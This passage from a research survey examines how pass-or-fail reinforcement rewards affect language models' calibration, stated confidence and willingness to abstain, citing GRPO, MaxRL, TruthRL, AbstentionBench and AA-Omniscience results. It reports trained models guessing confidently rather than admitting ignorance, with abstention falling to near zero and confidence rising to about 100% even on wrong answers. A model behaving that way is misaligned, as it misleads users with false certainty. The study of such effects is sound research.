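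In the artificial test, the GRPO-trained model forecast 0.99 for every category with a true probability above one half and 0.01 for every category below it. Accuracy was almost the same for all four algorithms, at 75% in the artificial test and 67% or 68% in the gene test, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the overconfidence.

A simplified group of responses shows how the division causes this. Suppose an event has a 0.7 chance of happening, half the responses forecast 0.7, and the other half forecast 0.8. The 0.8 forecast earns 0.13 more than the 0.7 forecast if the event happens and 0.41 less if it doesn't. On average it earns 0.03 less, so the reward favours the honest forecast of 0.7.

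But every response in the group faces the same outcome, and GRPO divides by the spread of rewards under that outcome. The better forecast therefore always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, regardless of how much their rewards differ. The bolder forecast wins 70% of the time, so its average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training now favours exaggeration. This makes training a contest in which the higher score wins, with the same incentive to exaggerate that Witkowski and colleagues found among human forecasters.

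Bereket and Leskovec reach the same conclusion in a more general analysis. When forecasts cluster above one half, rewards vary more if the event doesn't happen, so dividing by their spread shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. They calculated a similar bias for the Brier score, but didn't train models with it. They also ruled out clipping, which limits the size of each update, as a cause of the overconfidence, because changing it made almost no difference in the artificial test.

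Removing the division fixed the calibration in both tests, which is strong evidence against using it for forecasting tasks. The size of the error in the gene test is less certain, because GRPO's score on held-out validation questions started to fall early in training and the researchers deliberately evaluated a late version to see where its forecasts would settle. The result also applies less directly to a model that states confidence in its own answers. Some responses in a group may then be right and others wrong, so the spread of rewards depends on correctness as well as stated confidence.

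### Paying for the best of several attempts

A developer can instead reward a group of k attempts if at least one is correct, a measure called *pass@k*. *Pass@K Policy Optimization (2025)* describes this as maximizing the best reward in the group instead of the average, and finds that it preserves variety and helps models solve more problems.

In the example with A and B, the average reward for k attempts is

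0.6[1 − (1 − s)ᵏ] + 0.4[1 − sᵏ]

Always answering A has an expected reward of 0.6 however many attempts the model gets, because the extra attempts repeat the first. With four attempts, the best mix of answers has an expected reward of 0.94. The share of A that maximizes expected reward is 1 for one attempt, 0.60 for two, 0.53 for four and 0.51 for eight. When there are two possible answers, two attempts give exactly the calibrated share, but more attempts push the model towards an even split, so rewarding variety can replace overconfidence with underconfidence.

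*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap (2026)* gives exact formulas for the advantages. The table compares ordinary GRPO with training on the best of four, using advantages calculated from these formulas for a group of 16 responses.

| Right answers out of 16 | GRPO: right answer | GRPO: wrong answer | Best of four: right answer | Best of four: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.61 | −0.20 |
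| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.02 | −0.07 |
| 13 | +0.48 | −2.08 | 0 | 0 |

Once 13 of the 16 answers are right, any four of them must include a right one, so the reward can't rise any further. Ordinary GRPO keeps reinforcing right answers until all 16 are right. This difference helps explain a result in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models (2025)*, which tracked *entropy*, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability. Entropy stayed relatively high when training rewarded the best of k attempts, but fell to a low level when training rewarded single attempts.

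*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* connects these rewards to the log loss. If p is the chance of success on a question, then

ln p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Each (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that k attempts all fail. Ordinary pass-or-fail training keeps only the first term, while the proposed method, MaxRL, keeps more terms as the number of samples grows. For the question with A and B, the best share is 1 with one term, 0.80 with two, 0.68 with three, and the calibrated 0.60 with the full series.

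The researchers compared MaxRL with GRPO on two small Qwen3 models and four mathematics benchmarks. In seven of the eight combinations, the MaxRL-trained model was more likely than both the starting model and the GRPO-trained model to get at least one of many samples right. During training, GRPO pushed success rates on individual questions towards 0 or 1, while MaxRL kept a broad range. This fits the theory but doesn't directly measure calibration. A success rate near 0 implies that the samples largely agree only if the model keeps making the same mistake.

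Another way to reward variety is to ask for several answers in a single response. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for each correct answer in a set. When a question has only one right answer, this is equivalent to pass@k. On the question with A and B, the model would earn the most reward by listing both.

They trained Qwen3-8B on medical diagnosis, on HotpotQA questions with some of the evidence removed, and on programming problems. They compared it with a model trained to give one answer. They either sampled that model repeatedly or asked it for several answers at once. Each cell below gives the score for correct answers in a set, followed by the accuracy of the top answer.

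| Task | Trained on one answer, sampled repeatedly | Trained on one answer, asked for several | Trained on several answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.62; 50% | 0.67; 42% | 0.79; 42% |
| HotpotQA with missing evidence | 0.17; 19% | 0.23; 17% | 0.27; 19% |
| Programming | 0.98; 29% | 0.95; 35% | 1.35; 49% |

The model trained to give several answers had the best coverage on all three tasks, though on diagnosis its top answer was less accurate than that of the model trained and prompted for one. The middle column shows that some of the gain on diagnosis and HotpotQA came from the prompt alone. For diagnosis, asking the single-answer model for a list raised its diversity score from 0.62 to 0.99 without further training. The model could still name alternatives that rarely appeared in repeated samples, so high agreement between samples doesn't necessarily mean training has erased the other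 answers.

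## Calibration measured before and after reinforcement training

Much of the worry about reinforcement training and calibration goes back to two plots in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. They compare the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions with its confidence, meaning the probability it gave to the letter of an answer. Confidence matched accuracy closely before the later stages of training and much less well afterwards. A year earlier, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that large pretrained models were well calibrated on similar questions.

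The reinforcement training in both papers used human preferences. Developers train a second model to predict which responses people prefer, then use its prediction as the reward. If people prefer answers that sound sure, this reward can directly favour confidence. Neither paper shows the effect of a pass-or-fail reward, because a program that compares a number with an answer key can't favour confidence in this way.

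Later papers often blur this difference. Tan and colleagues cite the GPT-4 report as evidence that models trained for accuracy tend to be overconfident. Damani and colleagues write that initially well-calibrated models tend to become overconfident, citing one paper on human feedback and one on machine translation. Fan and colleagues cite Bereket and Leskovec, who rewarded their models with the log score. There is much less direct evidence on pass-or-fail rewards than these citations suggest. The training runs described below all used small open models, with at most about 8 billion parameters.

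### How well calibrated models are to begin with

Calibration results depend on which kind of confidence is measured. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 such evaluations on four families of models, using trivia, hard factual questions and mathematics problems. When pretrained models answered directly, in a word or a sentence, nearly all of them were well calibrated, including models with under a billion parameters.

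Their explanation starts from the log loss that pretraining minimizes. For example, a model might give its most common answer to each of a set of questions 70% of the time, when that answer is right for only 60% of the questions. Its average log loss on these questions, counting only whether the most common answer is right, is 0.696, and would fall to 0.673 if the model gave that answer 60% of the time instead. Training should make an improvement this simple, provided the model can predict how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such improvement remains. The claim that pretraining makes these improvements is partly conjecture, though their experiments support it.

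A model that reasons step by step usually can't predict its own answer in advance, and calibration broke down in this setting. On grade-school mathematics, pretrained models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of the samples. Pass-or-fail training usually starts from models that reason this way, so it might improve calibration at first when it makes samples agree more often.

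Many of the models with further training were overconfident. In their closest approach to a controlled test, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. One was only pretrained, one had also learned to imitate example responses, and one had then been trained with *direct preference optimization*, which uses pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. Only the last was badly calibrated. This fits the theory, since pretraining and imitation both minimize the log loss and preference optimization doesn't. But preference optimization doesn't check responses against an answer key, so the comparison doesn't directly test pass-or-fail rewards. The abstract also claims that reinforcement learning "systematically breaks" calibration, while the body of the paper claims only that it can.

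Stated confidence, by contrast, is too high even before pass-or-fail training begins. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* sampled ten responses per question from three off-the-shelf models. For each model, fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers clustered at the same high values as right ones. Ma and colleagues tested a range of off-the-shelf models on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions and found an ECE above 0.3 for every model.

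Those models had already been through several kinds of training, but the Qwen2.5-7B model that Damani and colleagues used was only pretrained. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.53 on HotpotQA. So a pretrained model can be well calibrated when confidence is measured by agreement among its answers, but badly calibrated in the confidence it writes. One likely reason is that pretraining rewards a model for spreading probability correctly across answers, but gives it little practice at matching a written percentage to its own accuracy.

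### The same model before and after

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with pass-or-fail rewards in two separate runs. One used 20,000 HotpotQA questions. A third of these lacked one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, and another third lacked both. The other run used 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They also repeated the HotpotQA run on two other models. They did not divide the advantages by the standard deviation, so their results can't be explained by the distortion that Bereket and Leskovec traced to that step.

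The table compares the stated confidence of each model before and after training.

| Model and training | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | Six other tasks | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Mathematics | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.56 → 0.47 |
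| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Five other tasks | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.52 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 16.4% → 61.7% | 0.79 → 0.38 | 0.55 → 0.51 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | Other tasks | 47.8% → 50.8% | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.56 → 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 61.1% → 62.7% | 0.34 → 0.36 | 0.53 → 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | Other tasks | 62.8% → 65.5% | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.59 → 0.62 |

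The abstract's claim that "ordinary RL hurts calibration" holds for Qwen2.5-7B, the paper's main model, only on tasks it wasn't trained on. On the training tasks, HotpotQA and mathematics, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell by about a third. For the other two models, ECE barely changed on tasks they weren't trained on.

AUROC gives the abstract's claim some support that ECE doesn't. On mathematics, ECE improved but AUROC dropped from 0.56 to 0.47, so after training the model's stated confidence no longer helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. The drop was clearest on the contest-style problems of MATH-500, where AUROC went from 0.59 to 0.45. On the HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, it went from 0.59 to 0.50, even though a missing paragraph is an obvious reason for doubt. However, stated confidence carried little information even before training, and Qwen3-8B's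 AUROC didn't fall.

Some of the improvement on HotpotQA probably comes from answer format. The researchers graded those answers by exact match, so a model that writes a full sentence where the key has one name gets no credit. OLMo-2-7B's rise from 16.4% to 61.7% is hard to explain by better reasoning alone. If many of its early "errors" were correct answers in the wrong form, then part of its early overconfidence was also a grading artefact, which training removed by teaching the model to write short answers.

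### Confidence close to 100% everywhere

The averages for the six unfamiliar tasks don't show how uniformly certain the trained model had become. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, so those two figures give an upper limit on Qwen2.5-7B's average confidence before training. After training on HotpotQA, its Brier score equalled its error rate, apart from rounding, on HotpotQA and each of the six tasks, a sign that it was almost completely certain of its answers.

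| Task | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 13.5% → 12.4% | 0.81 → 0.88 | At most 0.95 → about 1 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 57.8% → 62.2% | 0.37 → 0.38 | At most 0.95 → about 1 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 88.6% → 90.8% | 0.00 → 0.09 | At most 0.89 → about 1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 39.5% → 39.5% | 0.51 → 0.60 | At most 0.91 → about 1 |
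| MATH-500 (contest-style mathematics) | 46.8% → 38.6% | 0.49 → 0.61 | At most 0.96 → about 1 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 73.5% → 80.1% | 0.22 → 0.20 | At most 0.96 → about 1 |

Confidence rose on all six tasks, whether accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. ECE improved only on GSM8K, where accuracy rose more than confidence did. On MATH-500, ECE worsened mostly because accuracy fell by eight points. The trained model looks well calibrated on CommonsenseQA compared with the other tasks, but Damani and colleagues point out that this is a coincidence. A model whose confidence is always near 100% will seem calibrated on any task where it is nearly always right.

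A model's stated confidence in a wrong answer can change little with training. One SimpleQA question asks who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, and the correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The model answered Lisa Levin with a stated confidence of 95% before training, and Laurence Smith with 100% after.

This rise is weak evidence of an effect of training, though, because the researchers asked the two models for their confidence in different ways. They instructed the starting model to analyse its confidence and write a number between 0 and 1. They didn't mention confidence in the trained model's instructions. Once it had answered, they added the start of a sentence about its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and the model filled in the number.

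Damani and colleagues also gave the trained model a longer prompt that asked it to list possible weaknesses in its answer before giving a confidence score. Its ECE on the six unfamiliar tasks was then 0.39, against 0.40 for the starting model, with almost the same accuracy. The choice of prompt might therefore explain the whole increase from 0.40 to 0.46. But this comparison isn't fair either, because the starting model never received the longer prompt.

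### Other runs with the same reward

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* also compares stated confidence before and after reinforcement training. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a pass-or-fail reward and tested it on sixteen benchmarks.

| Benchmarks | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight in mathematics | 59.3% → 64.2% | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.33 → 0.31 | 0.72 → 0.73 |
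| Eight in other subjects | 45.4% → 43.9% | 0.47 → 0.52 | 0.45 → 0.50 | 0.66 → 0.64 |

Calibration error again fell in mathematics, which the model trained on, and rose in other subjects. If nearly all of the error was overconfidence, average confidence rose by similar amounts in both, from about 0.94 to 0.96 in mathematics and from about 0.92 to 0.95 elsewhere. The error moved in opposite directions mainly because accuracy rose by almost five points in mathematics and fell by one and a half in other subjects.

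Qwen3-8B kept its ability to rank its answers, with an AUROC of 0.73 in mathematics after training. Pass-or-fail training therefore does not always reduce AUROC to 0.50, as it did in Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3-8B had been through much more training before the experiment, which may have made its stated confidence more robust.

Ma and colleagues measured confidence throughout training, not just before and after. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, with its long-reasoning mode turned off, and tested it on the 2024 AIME contest, sampling eight answers to each problem. Average confidence rose steadily from about 0.88 to above 0.98, while its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Positive calibration error, which counts only overconfidence, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

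They call the quantity "predicted confidence", but it is probably output probability, since the final figures they report for the two are the same. It is more likely the probability of a short final answer than of a whole written solution, which would be far below 0.88. If so, the theory of reinforcement updates predicts a rise, because GRPO changes output probabilities directly. The rise in confidence is better evidence than the rise in positive calibration error. The contest has only 30 problems, so a change of 0.05 in that error could easily be noise, and its final figure is inconsistent with the ECE reported beside it.

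The result is also more worrying than a similar rise on unfamiliar tasks, because the model was tested on the subject it had trained on. In the two comparisons of stated confidence, accuracy on the training subject rose enough to outweigh the extra confidence. If the figures in this comparison are right, accuracy did not rise enough to do so.

Tan and colleagues trained three small models on up to four datasets with each of eight rewards, holding everything else constant. One reward was pass-or-fail, and the other seven also scored the model's stated confidence. The pass-or-fail reward left the models more overconfident than the other seven did, and overconfidence mostly declined as the rewards penalized it more heavily. The exception was Qwen3-4B on a set of difficult math problems, where many answers were in an invalid format and counted as wrong.

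The reward closest to pass-or-fail in their experiments is strictly proper, but when an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, claiming certainty lowers expected reward by only about 0.009, compared with 0.09 under the Brier score. Models trained with it were only slightly less overconfident than those trained with the pass-or-fail reward. So it takes a reasonably strong penalty to bring stated confidence down.

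This is good evidence that the choice of reward matters. But it comes from comparing finished models with one another, so it can't show whether pass-or-fail training raised confidence or just failed to lower it.

### Models that reason at length

Pass-or-fail training does not seem to always make models more overconfident. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models, which are known for this kind of training and write long chains of thought before answering, with ordinary models from the same families. Each model chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset, the reasoning model was better on every measure of calibration.

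That count should exclude two of the six models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode. Their published results are identical to the third decimal place on every dataset, which two different models would not produce. Without them, the count is 21 of 24, still a clear majority.

Better accuracy doesn't explain why the reasoning models were better calibrated. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was right 71.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.129, and a reasoning model built from the same family was right 72.7% of the time with an ECE of 0.042. The ordinary Qwen model put more than 80% of its answers in the two highest confidence levels, while the reasoning model spread its answers over a wider range. On another set of factual questions, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was seven points less accurate than the ordinary version but had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC.

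Yoon and colleagues attribute the gain to what the models write while they think. They asked the models for an answer and a confidence level before the reasoning began and after every 10% of it. As the reasoning went on, calibration mostly improved for the reasoning models but not for the ordinary ones. They then removed the passages in one model's reasoning where it tried alternatives or went back on a step. Accuracy stayed about the same, but ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161.

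The same benefit appeared without any training. When the researchers showed ordinary models three examples of slow, self-questioning reasoning and asked them to answer in that style, GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029. Making a reasoning model think for longer did not reliably help, so the content of the reasoning seems to matter more than its length.

This comparison suggests an indirect way that pass-or-fail training could improve calibration. If a model learns from the reward to check its work because checking leads to more right answers, it will also write down more reasons for doubt, which can lower its stated confidence when it is wrong. But the comparison isn't a before-and-after test of a pass-or-fail reward. The ordinary models had been trained on human preferences, among other things, and at least one of the reasoning models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions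 and had no reinforcement training of its own.

After pass-or-fail training, the model in the experiment by Damani and colleagues had little room to reconsider its answers, because its responses to HotpotQA averaged only 92 tokens. Results from the small models that became certain of everything may therefore not apply well to models that reason for thousands of tokens.

Long reasoning does not eliminate overconfidence, however. The reasoning model that did well on TriviaQA still rarely stated a confidence below 55%, and its ECE on the harder factual questions was 0.195. According to Damani and colleagues' summary, *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that reasoning models are also overconfident and that deeper reasoning can make them more so, although asking them to examine their own reasoning can help.

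### Figures for leading commercial models

Calibration figures for larger models appear in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* paper on Humanity's Last Exam by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a large group of contributors. The exam has 2,500 very difficult questions, and each model gives a confidence from 0% to 100% with its answer. The error in the table is a root-mean-square version of ECE, which squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more.

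| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (questions without images) | 8.5% | 73% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% |

The table covers models from 2024 and 2025, all since replaced by newer ones. The models best known for reinforcement training on checkable problems are not the worst calibrated. OpenAI's o1 was slightly better calibrated than GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 was better than both. GPT-5's calibration improved by more than its accuracy alone can explain. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus calibration error, so GPT-5's was at most about 75%, while GPT-4o's was probably above 80%. But these models differ in size, data and every stage of training, and the companies disclose little about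 their rewards, so we can learn almost nothing from the table about the effect of a pass-or-fail reward.

The way the exam's questions were chosen also exaggerates overconfidence. Contributors tried each question on several leading models, and the organizers accepted only questions the models got wrong. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 70% confidence to a thousand answers, of which 300 are wrong. On an exam made up of just those 300 questions, the model would have 70% confidence and 0% accuracy. Models released after the exam weren't used to filter the questions, which may explain some of their advantage over the older ones.

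### Created, left in place, or carried to new tasks

A model can be overconfident after pass-or-fail training for different reasons, each of which would need a different remedy. Training may have created the overconfidence, left existing overconfidence in place, or raised confidence on all tasks while raising accuracy only on the tasks it covered.

Showing that training creates overconfidence requires a model that was well calibrated at the start. Pretrained models are well calibrated when confidence is measured as agreement between direct answers. Pass-or-fail training pulls a model towards a single answer, which is a good theoretical reason to expect it to damage this calibration. The Mistral comparison shows such damage, but from preference training. Ma and colleagues found an increase in predicted confidence, which is consistent with the claim, but their model was already overconfident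 before training. A direct test would require sampling many answers from the same model before and after a pass-or-fail run and comparing their agreement with their accuracy.

There is hardly any evidence that reinforcement training creates miscalibration in stated confidence. Of the six tasks in the table, the model started out calibrated only on CommonsenseQA, where ECE rose from 0.00 to 0.09. Even that initial calibration was partly luck, because the model's average confidence was around 0.9 or a little higher on most tasks, and it happened to be right 89% of the time on this one.

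Most of the overconfidence was present before reinforcement training. During training, Qwen2.5-7B's ECE on the six unfamiliar tasks rose from 0.40 to 0.46, and Qwen3-8B's ECE in subjects other than mathematics rose from 0.47 to 0.52. The comparison of eight rewards fits this account well, since existing overconfidence should persist under a reward that does not penalize it and shrink under one that does. Fan and colleagues likewise conclude that calibration "does not emerge from a correctness reward" and that developers have to train for it.

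The training update gives a further reason to expect persistence. Suppose a model writes its reasoning, its answer and then a confidence c. Once the answer is fixed, its advantage A is the same whatever number follows. If π(c) is the probability of writing c, the average push on those probabilities is

A × Σ π(c) × (change in ln π(c)) = A × (change in Σ π(c)) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Numbers that follow right answers are reinforced and numbers that follow wrong ones are discouraged, but for any given answer these pushes cancel out on average. (This sets aside the limits on the size of an update.) Stated confidence can still drift through chance, or because the parameters that produce it also produce the answer. In the runs by Damani and colleagues, the model didn't state any confidence during pass-or-fail training, so whatever change training caused must have come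 through those shared parameters.

The best explanation for why ECE improved in some tests and worsened in others is that confidence rises on all tasks, while accuracy rises only on familiar ones. Training Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA raised its average confidence by at least 0.07 both on HotpotQA and on the six unfamiliar tasks. Its accuracy rose by 23 points on HotpotQA but by less than one point on the others. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern after training on mathematics.

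The size of this effect is uncertain. It is about 0.05 in ECE in the two models that show it clearly, and in one of them it disappeared with a different prompt. OLMo-2-7B showed no increase on unfamiliar tasks, and Qwen3-8B showed almost none when its training data came from HotpotQA instead of mathematics. In that run, its accuracy on the unfamiliar tasks rose by almost three points, enough to offset most of the added confidence.

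## Guessing, abstention and risk-taking in trained models

An overconfident model does the most harm when it gives an answer it should have withheld. A pass-or-fail reward favours answering every time, but only experiments can show how much training with it reduces abstention in practice.

The GRPO update does predict the direction, because it discourages abstention on questions the model sometimes gets right and never encourages it on others. Wrong answers get no more reward than abstentions, but the update still reinforces attempts overall because some of them are right.

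### How far abstention falls

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the clearest before-and-after comparison in *TruthRL*. They used GRPO to train two small chat models on factual questions. One of their rewards was +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. In GRPO, this gives exactly the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0.

The researchers then tested the models on four sets of factual questions, without documents to consult. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct abstained on 14.8% of the questions before training and on none afterwards. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 15.9% to 0.8%. Accuracy rose by five or six percentage points and errors rose by nine or ten, so between 30% and 40% of the lost abstentions became right answers and the rest became wrong ones.

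Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, studied questions that have no answer. They trained four small models with a pass-or-fail reward on about 40,000 competition problems, and every prompt told the model to write "I don't know" if it didn't know. On UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the time before training and 8% after. The other three models refused 1% of the time or less after training. Before training, though, most of the models refused unanswerable questions only 0 to 20% of the time on average, so their refusal rates had little room to fall.

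Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, on which only "I don't know" earned a reward. The table compares the models after ordinary pass-or-fail training with the same models after training on the mixture.

| Model | Refusals, UMWP | Refusals, SelfAware (unanswerable factual questions) | Accuracy, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% |
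| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% |

The reward in the mixture is still 1 or 0, but "I don't know" is now sometimes the correct answer. A model that maximizes this reward should abstain when the question is more likely to be unanswerable than its best answer is to be right. For example, if it sees a 10% chance that the question is unanswerable, it should abstain when its best answer has a 5% chance of being right and guess when that chance is 15%. It should always guess on a problem that certainly has a solution, so training on the mixture doesn't directly teach a model to admit that a problem is too hard for it.

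The refusal rates on SelfAware may also overstate how well the method works. Shi and colleagues checked accuracy on answerable mathematics questions, where most drops in accuracy were under five points, but not on answerable factual questions. A model that had learned to refuse everything except mathematics would score 100% on SelfAware.

### Smaller losses in a longer pipeline

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that call for abstention. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. The paper's main measure is *recall*, the share of such questions on which a model abstains. Because the Tülu 3 developers released a copy of their model after each training stage, Kirichenko and colleagues could measure the effect of the pass-or-fail stage.

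| Training so far | Recall, 8B model | Accuracy, 8B model | Recall, 70B model | Accuracy, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| + imitation of example responses | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| + preference training | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| + pass-or-fail reward | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

The last stage lowered the score by one or two percentage points. That drop is small given that the study's automated judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time, but it appears at both model sizes. Differences in the questions and the scoring may explain why Wei and Shi found much larger drops. Most of the questions in *AbstentionBench* are far from the mathematics and formatting tasks that Tülu 3 was rewarded for. The judge also accepted a caveat or a request for clarification as an abstention, while Shi and colleagues counted only the exact words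 "I don't know".

Kirichenko and colleagues' better-known result is that reasoning training reduces abstention by 24% on average. This is the mean of two drops in recall, from 0.66 to 0.46 for a Llama model and from 0.71 to 0.43 for a Qwen model. Neither drop isolates the effect of the reward, because both models learned to reason by imitating written solutions. The Llama model's solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, so it may have picked up a habit of answering that R1 acquired in reinforcement training, but the comparison can't establish that. OpenAI's o1, which did have reinforcement training, had a recall of 0.66, close to GPT-4o's 0.69.

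The two imitation-trained models often expressed doubts in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. When the researchers let the Qwen model reason for longer, its accuracy rose, while its abstention stayed flat or fell. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. The problem seems to be partly that such models don't act on their doubts.

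### Current models on a test that penalizes errors

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual recall on which a wrong answer scores lower than an abstention. The questions cover fields such as law, health and software engineering. The prompt, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, a penalty of 1 per error.

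At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 54. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest *hallucination rate*, at 4%.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread, because it isn't the share of answers that are wrong. It is

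wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

so right answers don't count at all. Suppose one model gets 90 questions right and 9 wrong and abstains on 1, while another gets 20 right and 40 wrong and abstains on 40. The first has a hallucination rate of 90% and the second has 50%, although the second makes more than four times as many errors.

The published figures are enough to work out roughly how the two leading approaches differ.

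| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |

(The first row adds up to 101 because of rounding.) Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon. When it can't answer correctly, it usually guesses, whereas Carbon usually abstains. Fable 5.1 is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, and Carbon is better if the harm is greater than that.

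Scores have improved quickly. When the test first appeared, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points, mainly because of its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The top score has since risen to 54, which probably understates the progress, because the current version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy. In April 2026 the lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis had measured was 17%, for Grok 4.20. Leading developers have evidently found ways to make models abstain, but some use them more than others. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, used a similar measure on another factual test. The Jais models mostly abstained when they couldn't answer correctly, while two of the three frontier models in the comparison mostly guessed.

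These differences can't be attributed to the reward, because the companies' models also differ in size, training data and every other stage of training. A company whose model abstains often may have rewarded abstention, trained the model on examples of it, or both. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) note in *Honesty over Accuracy* that developers of frontier reasoning models don't document their reward functions.

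### Paying for three outcomes

The obvious remedy is to use the exam-style penalty as a training reward, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer. If a group of n responses contains R right answers and W wrong ones, the average reward is (R − LW)/n. An abstention earns 0, so its advantage is positive when R is less than LW, or equivalently when

R/(R + W) < L/(1 + L)

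The left side is the accuracy of the attempts, and the right side is the confidence threshold. The update therefore reinforces abstention on questions where accuracy is below the threshold and discourages it elsewhere.

Wei and colleagues call any group with an abstention and at least one right answer "anti-abstention". But with L = 1, a group of four right answers, eight wrong ones and four abstentions has an average reward of −0.25. The abstentions score above that average, so training makes them more common.

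They trained the same two models with L = 1. The table gives averages over the four question sets, again without documents.

| Model and reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two outcomes | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three outcomes | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
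| Qwen2.5-7B, two outcomes | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, three outcomes | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

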